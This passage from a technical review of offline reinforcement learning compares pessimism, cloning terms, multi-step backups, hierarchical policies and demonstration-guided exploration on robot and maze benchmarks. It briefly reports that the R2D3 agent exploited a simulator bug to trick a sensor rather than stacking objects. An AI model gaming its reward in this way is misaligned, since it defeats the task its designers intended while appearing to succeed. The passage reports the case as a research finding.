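The actor keeps TD3+BC's behaviour-cloning term. Chung and colleagues also retuned ReBRAC, which trains its actor in the same way, and tested a version of their method that takes later states from recorded runs instead of a model. Each environment has five tasks, each with a fixed goal and labelled rewards, so these are not tests of a goal-conditioned policy. With 10 million transitions, the average success rates were:

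| Environment | ReBRAC | Recorded runs | UHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 4 | 1 | 56 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 4×5 puzzle | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 2 | 46 | 10 |

The three-cube result shows how much a new critic can improve results while the cloning term stays in place. The humanoid result shows the method's weakness, since an inaccurate model of a complicated body is less useful than the recorded runs.

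The same paper reports poor results for uncertainty penalties, the kind with the strongest theoretical guarantees. MOPO lowers the reward in predicted states where its model is uncertain, and MOBILE applies a related penalty based on disagreement between critic targets. Across 50 standard tasks, they averaged 4% and 10%, compared with 45% for a method that used a one-step model without such a penalty. Chung and colleagues suggest that these penalties hinder learning when rewards are sparse, which is plausible because the penalties add up along a route, as CQL's do. But the methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

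Neither paper ran CQL. Moving eight cubes remains close to unsolved. SHARSA and DCRL had success rates of 15% and 5%, and the other twelve methods never succeeded. The long-task comparisons leave out OGBench's giant mazes with stitch data, where the best of the original six methods reached 2% with the ant and 3% with the humanoid.

### Pessimism and goals that the data lacks

A learner may also face a goal that never appears in its data. In the puzzles, this becomes more likely as the grid grows and the number of possible button patterns rises. IQL solved 95% of test cases on the 3×3 grid (512 patterns), 26% on the 4×4 grid (65,536 patterns) and 12% on the 4×6 grid (16.8 million patterns). Larger puzzles also need more button presses, so unfamiliar goals only partly explain the drop.

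One possible cause is excessive pessimism, since a method that lowers the value of everything unfamiliar may also reject good actions on the way to a new goal. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) cites several studies that link too much conservatism to poor generalisation to untried actions or to difficulty in stitching. The developers of MCQ, the "mildly conservative" method that beat CQL on the running robots, concluded that pessimism should be as mild as possible.

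Weltevrede and colleagues argue that the structure of the pessimism matters more than its amount. In their example, a two-jointed arm must reach the centre of a circle with its hand, and its shoulder can be anywhere on the circle. Moving the shoulder changes the direction to the centre, so the problem resembles reaching for a new goal. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best. Pessimism is symmetric if it lowers the values equally in rotated copies of a state.

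They prove that symmetric pessimism can be arbitrarily large without harming the policy in new positions. The proof concerns extremely wide networks that learn to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values, and it has three steps:

1. The average of infinitely many such networks, trained on every rotation, is exactly symmetric. This is an earlier result by other researchers.
2. Training on only a few rotations makes the average slightly asymmetric, and a single network differs slightly from the average. Both deviations have limits.
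3. If the best action's value leads the others by more than these deviations can change it, the same action still comes first in a new position.

A second theorem describes cases where mild but asymmetric pessimism guarantees a bad policy in new positions, while much stronger symmetric pessimism guarantees an optimal one.

The first theorem assumes that the pessimistic values rank a best action first in training, by a large enough margin. This assumption can fail under CQL, as it did on the fifty-step route when α was too large. Symmetry would not help in that case, because the ranking would also be wrong in every rotated copy.

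Weltevrede and colleagues first tested the theorems by training networks on artificial values for four shoulder positions, then measuring the return in 100 others. The maximum return is about 1:

| Largest underestimate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

In the upper row, generalisation probably improves with more pessimism because the symmetric version subtracted the penalty only from the wrong actions, so a larger penalty also gave the best action a larger lead. CQL has no information about which actions are wrong. In the lower row, more pessimism clearly did harm, so the amount also matters when the penalty has the wrong structure.

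In the offline test, IQL and CQL learned from ten runs recorded at a single shoulder position. Weltevrede and colleagues compared two ways of teaching them the symmetry. One adds copies of the data rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. The other is a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different outputs on a state and its rotated copy. The average returns in new positions were:

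| Method and data | Neither | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both remedies helped both methods a great deal. For CQL, the consistency loss was clearly better than rotated copies only on expert data. The comparison does not vary CQL's α separately, so it doesn't show whether milder pessimism would also have improved generalisation. Most of the opposing studies concern untried actions in a familiar environment, so each view could be right for the problem it addresses. Both remedies also require knowing the symmetry in advance, and a maze with irregular walls has no rotation that leaves the best route unchanged.

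## Experiments that vary the horizon and the amount of data

In the same study as their combination lock, Park and colleagues gave offline methods a thousand times as much data on long sparse-reward tasks, and most still failed. More data improves coverage and makes the estimated values of rare actions more reliable, so this result suggests that a shortage of data isn't the main reason most of these methods fail.

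### From a million transitions to a billion

Park and colleagues used three of the hardest OGBench tasks (the 4×5 and 4×6 button puzzles and the humanoid's giant maze) and added a fourth in which a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. For each task they generated up to a billion transitions with OGBench's scripts. The largest cube and puzzle datasets hold about a million runs each.

They also removed other difficulties by giving the policies exact positions instead of camera images and leaving out test goals that might require generalising beyond the data.

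Four methods learned from this data. Flow cloning turns random noise into an action in ten small steps, so it can represent several distinct good actions without averaging them. SAC+BC adds TD3+BC's squared-error cloning term to soft actor-critic, a method that rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied. The other two were IQL and contrastive learning. After five million training updates, the success rates in percent were:

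| Task | Transitions | Cloning | IQL | Contrastive | SAC+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×5 puzzle | 1 million | 0 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| 4×5 puzzle | 10 million | 1 | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| 4×5 puzzle | 100 million | 0 | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 10 million | 0 | 18 | 0 | 14 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 100 million | 0 | 13 | 2 | 14 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 1 million | 1 | 1 | 40 | 3 |
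| Humanoid, giant maze | 10 million | 5 | 17 | 84 | 25 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 100 million | 6 | 17 | 76 | 36 |
| Eight cubes | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a billion transitions, the three methods that learn values scored between 12% and 19% on the puzzles. All four methods still scored 0 on the cubes.

A score near 20% on a puzzle comes from a policy that reaches only one of the five test goals, but reaches it in most attempts. On the 4×5 puzzle with a billion transitions, IQL reached one goal in 97% of attempts, and contrastive learning and SAC+BC reached the same goal in 96% and 79%. None of them ever reached another goal, and a hundred times more data did not change that.

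Poor coverage is an unlikely explanation. When there were only two cubes or a 4×4 grid of buttons, the methods generally improved with more data from the same scripts. Another method, SHARSA, later solved 96% of the 4×5 tests after training on the same billion transitions.

A small network is a more plausible cause, so Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC with up to 591 million parameters, about 35 times as many as before. Training took eight days. The larger networks helped on some of the four tasks but fully solved none, and success sometimes fell as the network grew. Transformers, ten critics instead of two, a more flexible policy and lower learning rates did not fix the problem either. Weight decay, larger batches and five times as many updates each helped in the maze, but not on the other three tasks.

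The number of updates still matters when comparing papers. With 100 million transitions, SAC+BC's success rate in the maze rose from 7% after one million updates to 36% after five million. In the earlier comparison with DCRL, the scores Jeon and Lee list for IQL, SAC+BC and contrastive learning on the largest datasets match the results after one million updates, so they understate what these methods can achieve in the maze with more updates.

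### The combination lock, step by step

The lock isolates one possible cause, the build-up of errors from bootstrapping. Its 256 to 4,096 states come in a random order, and each has one action that moves the learner forward and one that sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches the last state. The network's input for each state is a string of bits unrelated to the right action, so it must memorise the right action for each state separately.

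Park and colleagues compared two versions of DQN:

1. The one-step version uses the ordinary backup. Its data contains every state and action equally often.
2. The 64-step version adds up 64 recorded rewards before it uses an estimated Q-value. Its data consists of segments that start in a random state and contain either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones.

They gave each version its own dataset because the one-step version did worse on the segments, and the 64-step version cannot train on single transitions. They then measured the training error, which is the difference between a Q-value and its backup target. They also measured the true error, which is the difference between a Q-value and the correct value. The correct value is the negative of the number of steps remaining.

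As the lock grew longer, the one-step version's success rate fell faster. The two versions had similar training errors, but the one-step version had much larger true errors, which grew with distance from the end. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower updates to the target network made little or no difference. Neither version used a conservative penalty or a cloning term, so bootstrapping can cause this failure without pessimism.

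The success rates are less convincing than the value errors, because the segments give the 64-step version an extra advantage. In the first state, a wrong action wastes one step, so its true value is only 1 lower than the right action's. In the segments, 63 more wrong actions always follow it, so its target is 64 lower, which makes the right action much easier to identify.

### How a small bias adds up

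One-step errors of the same sign add up along a route, so the true error can be large even when the training error is small. Suppose every Q-value in the lock settles 0.05 above its backup target. In a lock with 4,096 states, the Q-value at the start depends on a chain of 4,095 one-step backups, so its error is about 205. With 64-step backups, the chain has only 64 links and the error is 3.2, although the training error is still 0.05.

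An error of 205 does no harm if it affects both actions equally. But in the first state, the right action's value is only 1 higher than the other's, so a difference of 1 between the two errors is enough to make the learner choose wrongly. The first states have both the largest errors and the smallest action gap.

Discounting limits the total bias, but the total can still be harmful. At γ = 0.999, which Park and colleagues used for the four robot tasks, a fixed bias per backup can add up to 1,000 times its size with one-step backups and about 20 times with 50-step backups. In a task with a single reward of 1, a bias of 0.001 per backup could therefore grow as large as the reward with one-step backups, but only to 0.02 with 50-step backups.

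Jeon and Lee reran the lock experiment with up to 2,048 states to test DCRL, which learns the values of short segments before those of longer ones. All the methods they compared used 64-step backups. DCRL's error stayed fairly flat as the lock grew, while the errors of ordinary 64-step backups rose rapidly.

Jeon and Lee attribute this to DCRL's shorter chain of dependent estimates, which has 5 links at 2,048 states instead of 31. But a shorter chain does not reduce a fixed bias, because joining 32 pieces takes 31 merges in any arrangement. If every merge overestimates the distance by the same amount, that error is still added 31 times. DCRL's advantage more likely comes from training each estimate after the ones it depends on, and from not taking a maximum when it joins the pieces.

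### Longer backups

Multi-step backups also helped on the robot tasks. Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC with 25-step backups in the puzzles and 50-step backups elsewhere. With a billion transitions, its success rate rose from 16% to 71% on the 4×5 puzzle and from 16% to 36% on the 4×6 puzzle. In the maze, it rose from 36% to 91% with 100 million transitions. The success rate stayed at 0 on the eight-cube task.

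With only a million transitions, the longer backups made SAC+BC worse. Its success rate fell from 17% to 0% on the 4×5 puzzle and from 9% to 0% on the 4×6 puzzle. On these puzzles, more data did little for one-step backups, and multi-step backups helped only with more data. An experiment that changed only the horizon or only the amount of data could easily have missed the benefit of changing both.

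Every version kept the cloning term, so its presence alone does not explain the original failures in the puzzles and the maze. Park and colleagues tuned the term's weight separately for each version, and in these tasks the best weight with multi-step backups was about a third of the best weight with one-step backups. A lower weight would be expected if more accurate values make it safer to depart from the data, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

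Park and colleagues also changed the actor's loss so that the cloning term would not dominate far from the goal. At γ = 0.999, the benefit of avoiding a wasted step is about seven times smaller at 3,000 steps from the goal than at 1,000. They replaced Q with its logit, log(Q/(1 − Q)), which reduces that factor to 1.5, and they describe this change as crucial on long tasks. The logit requires rewards of 0 and 1, which keep correct Q-values between 0 and 1.

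Like conservative Peng's Q(λ), these longer backups are biased towards the recorded behaviour. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step methods assume that behaviour is nearly optimal within short segments.

### Policies that choose a subgoal first

Even with perfect values, a policy has to learn which immediate action suits each distant goal. In a maze, the right action depends on the whole layout. A hierarchical policy like HIQL's simplifies this by first choosing a subgoal, 25 or 50 steps ahead in these experiments.

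Park and colleagues tested this idea separately from the longer backups. Hierarchical cloning learns to choose both subgoals and actions by imitation and estimates no values. HIQL uses values from one-step backups for both. With 100 million transitions, the success rates in percent were:

| Task | Cloning | Hierarchical cloning | HIQL | SAC+BC | Multi-step SAC+BC | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
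| 4×5 puzzle | 0 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 71 | 96 | 94 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 0 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 21 | 64 | 72 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 6 | 27 | 76 | 36 | 91 | 53 | 68 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 26 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 22 |

Hierarchy and multi-step backups helped on different tasks. On the eight-cube task, every method without a hierarchy scored 0, while hierarchical cloning succeeded in 26% of attempts without estimating any values. On the puzzles, hierarchy alone added little and multi-step backups helped much more. "Long horizon" therefore covers at least two problems, and it is impossible to tell from a low score alone which one a method has.

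### SHARSA

SHARSA, developed by Park and colleagues, shortens both horizons. It trains two flow-cloning policies, one to propose subgoals and the other to choose actions that reach them. It also uses SARSA, a way of learning the value of recorded behaviour, to train a critic that estimates how well that behaviour would do after reaching each subgoal. The critic is trained using multi-step backups without a maximum. At test time, SHARSA draws 32 subgoals from the first policy, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and uses the second policy to choose an action. Double SHARSA also draws 32 possible actions and uses another critic to pick the best.

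SHARSA stays near the data without a conservative penalty or a cloning term in the critic. It chooses only from subgoals that the cloned policy proposes, but it does not penalise rare ones. A subgoal with a 10% chance of being drawn each time appears among the 32 candidates 97% of the time, and one with a 1% chance appears 28% of the time. This resembles the support constraint in batch-constrained Q-learning, except that rarer subgoals are gradually less likely to be candidates instead of being excluded below a fixed cutoff.

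Replacing the SARSA critic with IQL's more optimistic values did not improve the results. Training the high-level policy by following the critic's gradient made them worse, especially on the puzzles. Each button in a puzzle is either on or off, so a small change to a subgoal may not correspond to any possible state.

SHARSA and its double version were the only methods with substantial success on all four tasks, but multi-step SAC+BC was much better in the maze. More data did not always help. SHARSA's success on the eight cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the dataset grew from 100 million to a billion transitions. Nearly all of that 21% came from a single goal, which it reached 99% of the time. On the 4×6 puzzle, there was one goal out of five that no method reached with any amount of data.

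Too little training may explain some of the decline. Five million updates with batches of 1,024 draw about five billion samples, or about 50 passes over 100 million transitions but only five over a billion. Park and colleagues do not report longer training for SHARSA, so this is a guess. They also point out that a two-level hierarchy reduces the build-up of errors but does not eliminate it, because the high-level critic still bootstraps from one subgoal to the next.

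### When distant training goals spoil nearby ones

Distant goals are harder to reach in ordinary tests for several reasons. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, separated these reasons with an oracle planner that always supplies an optimal subgoal at a fixed, short distance. The learned policy never has to find a long route, so any remaining failures come from how it pursues nearby goals.

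One study trained policies on goals at different distances along the recorded runs, then tested all of them with the same oracle. The tasks involved two to four cubes, or a scene with several kinds of objects. Cloned policies became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals when their training included more distant ones. Policies trained with reinforcement learning also got worse, but less so. The size of the drop depended on the training loss and the type of policy. Mixing in unrelated goals harmed every method.

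They attribute this to distant goals revealing little about which action to take now. Suppose a script moves three cubes in random order. A goal recorded after the first move shows which cube moved first, which gives 1.58 bits of information about the first choice. A goal recorded after all three moves fits all six orders equally well, so it gives none. Zhou and colleagues prove that, when the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state, moving the goal further away can never increase the information it gives about the current action. An action can affect a distant state only through the nearer states on the way, and later behaviour may erase its effects.

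They then bound how much a trained policy can depend on its goal:

E[TV(π*, β)²] ≤ E[Δ²] / (8T²) + I(A; G | S)

Here β is the recorded behaviour in a state, regardless of the goal. The trained policy π* reweights the actions recorded for a given state and goal by exp(Q/T), where T is a temperature. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of actions. Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values among the recorded actions. I(A; G | S) is the information the goal gives about the action once the state is known.

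The proof compares both policies with a goal-conditioned clone:

- Reweighting the clone by exp(Q/T) cannot change it much if the Q-values are nearly equal. This gives the term with Δ.
- The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clone and β is exactly the information in the goal. This gives the other term.
- Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the triangle inequality then combine the two steps.

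Both terms can shrink with distance from the goal. At γ = 0.99, wasting a step 100 steps from the goal lowers the return by 0.0037. Suppose this is the largest difference in return between recorded actions, T is 0.1, and the goal gives no information about the action. The bound then keeps the policy within about 1.3 percentage points of goal-blind behaviour. At 300 steps, the limit is about 0.2 points. A behaviour-cloned policy has only the information term, which fits the finding that reinforcement learning degrades less.

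The bound does not directly explain why training on distant goals would damage behaviour near a goal. A policy stored as a table could ignore distant goals and still follow nearby ones perfectly. A network shares its parameters across all distances, so it may learn to ignore the goal input everywhere. To check this, Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in the goal or the state alter the policy's action. In policies trained on more distant goals, the goal accounted for a smaller share of this total sensitivity, even when the goal was close.

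A lack of practice with nearby goals is a simpler cause that may also contribute. If training goals are spread evenly over the next 1,000 steps, only 1% lie within 10 steps, compared with about 10% if their distances follow a geometric distribution with γ = 0.99. The main experiments do not separate this lack of practice from the loss of information, and some policies trained with geometric distances still performed well even though their training included distant goals.

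### Copying a short-horizon policy's sensitivities

The proposed remedy builds on SAW, a method in which a policy for distant goals imitates a teacher trained only on nearby subgoals. SAW copies the teacher's actions. Zhou and colleagues also train the student to match how the teacher's action would change if the state changed slightly, a method they call Sobolev bootstrapping. They leave out sensitivity to the goal because the teacher and the student receive different goals. The student nevertheless became more sensitive to its goal as well. On OGBench's standard datasets, the success rates in percent were:

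| Task | IQL | SAW | SAW with copied sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 40 | 40 | 57 |
| Three cubes | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 95 | 9 | 15 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 26 | 26 | 41 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 73 | 87 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 35 | 39 |

The three-cube result supports the explanation best. When the task was to move one cube while two others lay nearby, copying the teacher's sensitivities to the state raised success from 18% to 74%. The policy had apparently been reacting to the two irrelevant cubes. Penalising all sensitivity to the state, without a teacher, raised success on this task only from 4% to 5%, so the gain depends on which sensitivities the policy learns.

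The gain in the ant maze also came partly from the student having a larger network than the teacher. When Zhou and colleagues made the two networks the same size, success there fell from 87% to 80%, while the three-cube result stayed at 30%. Better use of the goal cannot make up for every other weakness, since IQL solved the 3×3 puzzle far more often. The remedy was also less reliable with RIS, a related method that generates its own subgoals. It raised success in the humanoid's large maze from 21% to 47%, but lowered it on a single cube from 81% to 59%. The remedy makes training take 1.6 to 3.8 times as long as with SAW.

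Zhou and colleagues also ran SHARSA on some of these standard datasets, which are far smaller than the billion-transition ones. It reached 72% in the giant ant maze, but only 5% with two cubes and 2% with three. They used its published settings with standard network and batch sizes, so better tuning might raise these scores. Still, a method that works over a long horizon when data is almost unlimited may do badly on a much shorter task when data is scarce.

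## What staying near the data costs in exploration

Offline training involves no exploration, so staying near the data doesn't reduce exploration until the agent begins to act. The agent could then try new actions and learn from the results, but a conservative penalty or a cloning term makes it less likely to try them.

### Why new actions go untried

Suppose the maze data contains only the eighty runs into the dead end. In square 3, CQL gives north, the recorded move, a higher value than the untried moves east and south. Online, the robot goes north and receives a reward of 0. This matches the critic's estimate, so training changes almost nothing and the robot goes north again.

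Most agents also take some random actions, but these seldom lead to a distant reward. If one action in ten is random and there are three to choose from, the robot makes a given move that its policy avoids about once in 30 chances, and a given sequence of three such moves about once in 27,000. A dense reward would raise the value of the first right move immediately, but with a sparse reward no value changes until the robot makes all three moves in a row.

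Even one success may not be enough to outweigh the penalty on a rare action. At α = 0.01, tabular CQL's penalty for always choosing an action that makes up 1% of the data is 0.99, almost as much as a single reward of 1. The penalty shrinks only as the action becomes more common in the data, so the policy has to keep taking the action to reduce it.

A cloning term that stays at full strength also limits exploration, because it holds each of the actor's actions close to a recorded one. If the term also covers new data, online training does little to loosen this constraint, since most new actions come from the same policy. But if the term is removed too early, a critic that has barely trained may give its highest values to actions that are worse than the cloned ones. The actor then learns those actions and forgets the cloned behaviour.

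### The drop at the start of fine-tuning

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) compared four offline methods on a simulated pick-and-place task with camera images and a reward only for success. All four started online fine-tuning at about half the maximum score. TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC (another method based on weighted cloning) then improved slowly. CQL first lost much of what it had learned offline and took a long time to regain it, but eventually did well.

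The cause is the scale of CQL's values. The penalty depends only on differences between actions, so it can push all the values in a state far below any return a real policy could earn. This does no harm offline if the best action still ranks first. Online, when the agent tries a poor action, the result raises that action's value to roughly its true level. The good actions' values are still too low, so the poor action now ranks above them and the policy switches to it. In the pick-and-place task, CQL's performance recovered while its Q-values rose to a realistic scale.

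Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, stops the downward push at the value of a reference policy μ, for which Nakamoto and colleagues use the behaviour policy. The penalty becomes

α · (E[max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s)), with a from the policy] − E[Q(s, a), with a from the data])

V^μ(s) is the reference policy's value in state s. Once Q(s, a) falls below V^μ(s), the maximum of the two no longer depends on Q(s, a), so the penalty stops pushing Q(s, a) down.

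Suppose the behaviour policy succeeds 30% of the time from some state, so V^μ is 0.3 if we ignore discounting. The offline policy has learned a good action with a true value of 0.6, and there is also a poor action worth 0.1. The estimates might change as follows when the agent tries the poor action:

| Action | True value | CQL before | CQL after | Cal-QL before | Cal-QL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
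| Good | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Poor | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

CQL switches to the poor action, but Cal-QL does not. Cal-QL prevents such a switch only when the action is worse than the reference policy. It would still switch to a mediocre action worth 0.4, because its estimate for the good action is only 0.35.

Nakamoto and colleagues usually estimate V^μ from the return collected over the rest of each recorded run. A network trained to predict these returns worked about as well in the kitchen tasks.

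### Maze and kitchen results

The next table gives scores before and after online fine-tuning. "Penalty dropped" means training offline with CQL, then online with soft actor-critic (SAC) and no penalty. "Mixed data only" means training SAC from scratch on old and new data together, so it has no score before fine-tuning.

| Task | IQL | CQL | Cal-QL | Penalty dropped | Mixed data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
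| Medium maze, play | 72 → 94 | 62 → 98 | 54 → 97 | 67 → 98 | 96 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 70 → 92 | 65 → 98 | 75 → 98 | 64 → 98 | 68 |
| Large maze, play | 41 → 51 | 34 → 76 | 26 → 90 | 21 → 0 | 0 |
| Large maze, diverse | 40 → 59 | 25 → 87 | 33 → 95 | 36 → 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen, partial | 40 → 60 | 71 → 75 | 67 → 79 | 71 → 0 | 7 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 48 → 48 | 56 → 50 | 38 → 80 | 59 → 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen, complete | 57 → 50 | 13 → 34 | 22 → 68 | 21 → 6 | 5 |

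Ordinary CQL more than doubled its scores in the large mazes with its penalty still on, so conservatism did not prevent the agent from learning there. Dropping the penalty gave far worse results, even though the agent kept training on the old data. Cal-QL's advantage was clearest in the kitchen tasks, where its final score was at least 30 points higher than CQL's on two of the three datasets.

Final scores leave out the cost of poor performance along the way. Regret measures the average shortfall over the whole online phase, on a scale where 1 is worst. Across 11 tasks, it was 0.22 for Cal-QL, 0.38 for IQL and 0.41 for CQL. Nakamoto and colleagues split regret into two parts:

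- the best policy's value minus the critic's highest estimate, which is large when the critic is too pessimistic
- the critic's highest estimate minus the current policy's true value, which is large when the critic is too optimistic

Conservatism limits the second part, and calibration limits the first.

Cal-QL helps most when the data is narrow. Nakamoto and colleagues recorded a scripted controller that always walked between the same two points in a medium maze. With this data, CQL's performance fell at the start of fine-tuning and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not fall. On diverse data from the same maze, the two methods behaved almost identically because CQL's values were rarely below the reference policy's.

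### Later results, and when to drop the penalty

Kim and Oh repeated some of these comparisons with their conservative version of Peng's Q(λ), which uses several recorded steps in each backup. After 250,000 offline updates and 300,000 online steps, the maze scores were:

| Maze and data | CQL | Cal-QL | Peng's Q(λ) with CQL's penalty | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 99.0 | 90.1 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
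| U-shaped, diverse | 76.9 | 75.2 | 90.4 | 99.2 |
| Medium, play | 94.4 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 97.4 |
| Medium, diverse | 98.8 | 96.3 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Large, play | 87.3 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Large, diverse | 65.3 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 90.4 |

RLPD starts from scratch, with no offline training, and draws half of each training batch from the old data. It also uses layer normalisation, several critics and many more updates per step, which may explain why it succeeds when mixed data scored zero in the previous table. Layer normalisation also determined whether ReBRAC succeeded or failed in these mazes. The earlier zeros therefore reflect an unstable critic more than the mixing of data.

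Cal-QL scored 15 to 21 points lower in the large mazes here than in its own paper, and it scored below CQL on the play data, where its 95% interval was ±18 points. Its advantage over CQL in the mazes is therefore uncertain. The kitchen results are stronger evidence for calibration, but Kim and Oh did not repeat them.

On the running, hopping and walking robots, where rewards are dense, dropping the penalty worked well. CQL followed by SAC beat Cal-QL on eight of nine datasets. Kim and Oh's method, which also drops its penalty online in these tasks, scored highest on all nine. On random hopping data it reached 102.0, compared with 17.7 for Cal-QL. Kim and Oh attribute this to a critic that is less pessimistic to begin with, so its values do not fall when fine-tuning starts. With CQL, a larger α offline led to a larger drop after the switch to SAC.

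The difference between the locomotion tasks and the large mazes probably comes from how quickly the agent can correct a mistake. A running robot loses reward as soon as it tries a bad movement, but a maze agent that leaves its route receives 0 whatever it does, until it happens to reach the goal again.

### Demonstrations as a guide to exploration

Data can also make exploration possible where an agent would otherwise never find a reward. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) introduces eight tasks in a simulated 3D world to test this. In one, the agent must find a stick, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and collect an apple in the next room. In seven of the eight tasks, the only positive reward comes at the end. The agent sees the world in first person and chooses among 46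 actions, and the layout and colours change in every episode.

R2D3 combines Q-learning with a network that has a memory. It has no conservative penalty or cloning loss, and it uses the 100 human demonstrations per task only as training data alongside its own experience. R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the demonstrators' average on four. Without demonstrations, the same agent never received a positive reward in at least 10 billion steps, and neither behavioural cloning nor a version of DQfD learned any of the tasks.

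On four of the six tasks R2D3 learned, a surprisingly small share of demonstrations, 1 in 256, worked best, and on the other two the share made little difference. With 32 sequences per batch, that is one demonstration every eight batches. A larger share may cause the network to overfit to 100 particular layouts.

The demonstrations changed the agent's behaviour well before it earned any reward. In a task that required pushing a coloured block onto a matching sensor, R2D3 began to learn from reward only after about 20 billion steps. At 5 billion, it was already spending more time near the blocks and moving them more often, while the agent without demonstrations wandered at random. In the ball task, R2D3 quickly learned to pick up and raise the stick. This is probably because training on the demonstrations raises the values of states on the way to the apple, so the agent explores near them.

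This weak influence also left R2D3 free to depart from the demonstrations. In a task that required stacking two objects, it found a bug that let it trick the sensor without stacking anything. No demonstrator had done this. R2D3 failed two tasks for different reasons. One required a long memory. In the other, only 54% of the demonstrations succeeded, and with 30 more demonstrations R2D3 solved the task in every training run.

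### When the cloning loss stays on

The Cycle-of-Learning method makes much heavier use of demonstrations. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, train the actor and critic on human demonstrations first. During online practice, they keep a cloning loss in the actor and draw 25% of every batch from the demonstrations. They removed parts of the method one at a time on a simulated lunar lander with dense rewards:

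| Version | Average reward during training |
|---|---|
| Full method | 262 |
| Without pre-training | 253 |
| DDPG without demonstrations | 153 |
| Cloning, then ordinary DDPG | −57 |
| Without the cloning loss | −106 |

Without the cloning loss, the agent did well at first, then deteriorated and suddenly collapsed several times. Pre-training mainly sped up the early stages. These averages come from only three training runs, and the result without the cloning loss varied enormously between them, so the ranking of the last two rows is unreliable.

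Goecks and colleagues also tested a version of the lander that gave its whole reward at the end of the episode. The full method learned about as well as before, while DDPG made no progress. Replacing the fixed 25% share with prioritised replay, which favours transitions with large errors, caused learning to break down after about 1.3 million steps. They did not report results without the cloning loss for this version. The final reward reflected how well the whole flight had gone, so it carried more information than a reward for success alone.

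### Using the recorded return as a minimum

A demonstration contains the whole route to the reward, but one-step backups pass its value back only one move at a time. Wilcox, Dedieu and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Augmented Actor-Critic for Sparse Reward Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this delay by changing the critic's target to

max(bootstrapped target, return that followed in the recorded run)

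On the fifty-step route, the start of a successful demonstration gets its full value of 0.605 on the first update, whereas one-step backups need 51 passes. A failed run has a return of 0, and the bootstrapped target replaces that return as soon as data from other runs raise the state's estimated value above 0.

Wilcox and colleagues added this change to six methods and tested them on five tasks, including moving a point through a narrow gap and pushing three blocks in turn. All the methods started with demonstrations and then practised online. On three of the tasks, CQL made almost no progress without the change but learned to complete the task reliably with it. Both versions included the conservative penalty, so it cannot fully explain CQL's failure. Slow propagation of value is a likely cause, although the new target also counteracts the penalty by keeping up the values of successful actions.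 Cal-QL also uses recorded returns as a lower bound on value, but applies the bound in the penalty instead of the backup.

Using the larger of the observed return and the critic's estimate as the target overestimates values when outcomes are random. Suppose a move leads to a state from which one run in ten succeeds, and the critic correctly values that state at 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the target is 1 after a success and 0.1 after a failure, so it averages 0.19, nearly twice the true value. Wilcox and colleagues found that overestimation can slow learning when rewards are dense.

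### Ways to relax the constraint

The simplest approach is to use demonstrations only for pre-training and then let the agent practise freely. Pettersson, Westphal and Riveiro tried this without a cloning loss on two video games in *Exploring demonstration pre-training with improved Deep Q-learning*. Pre-training improved learning in a car-racing game but worsened results in Space Invaders, where the agent seemed to forget behaviours it had picked up from the demonstrations. Both games give frequent rewards, so an agent that forgets can relearn from its own play.

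With sparse rewards, forgetting is much more serious. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, compared several approaches on 11 robot-arm and robot-hand tasks with a reward only for success, mostly with 200 expert demonstrations each. All the approaches used the same actor-critic method, XQC:

- With pre-training alone, the agent forgot the cloned policy and consistently failed to recover.
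- With demonstrations mixed into every batch, the agent could find the reward again, but on some tasks it needed 500,000 to a million extra steps to catch up with XQCfD.
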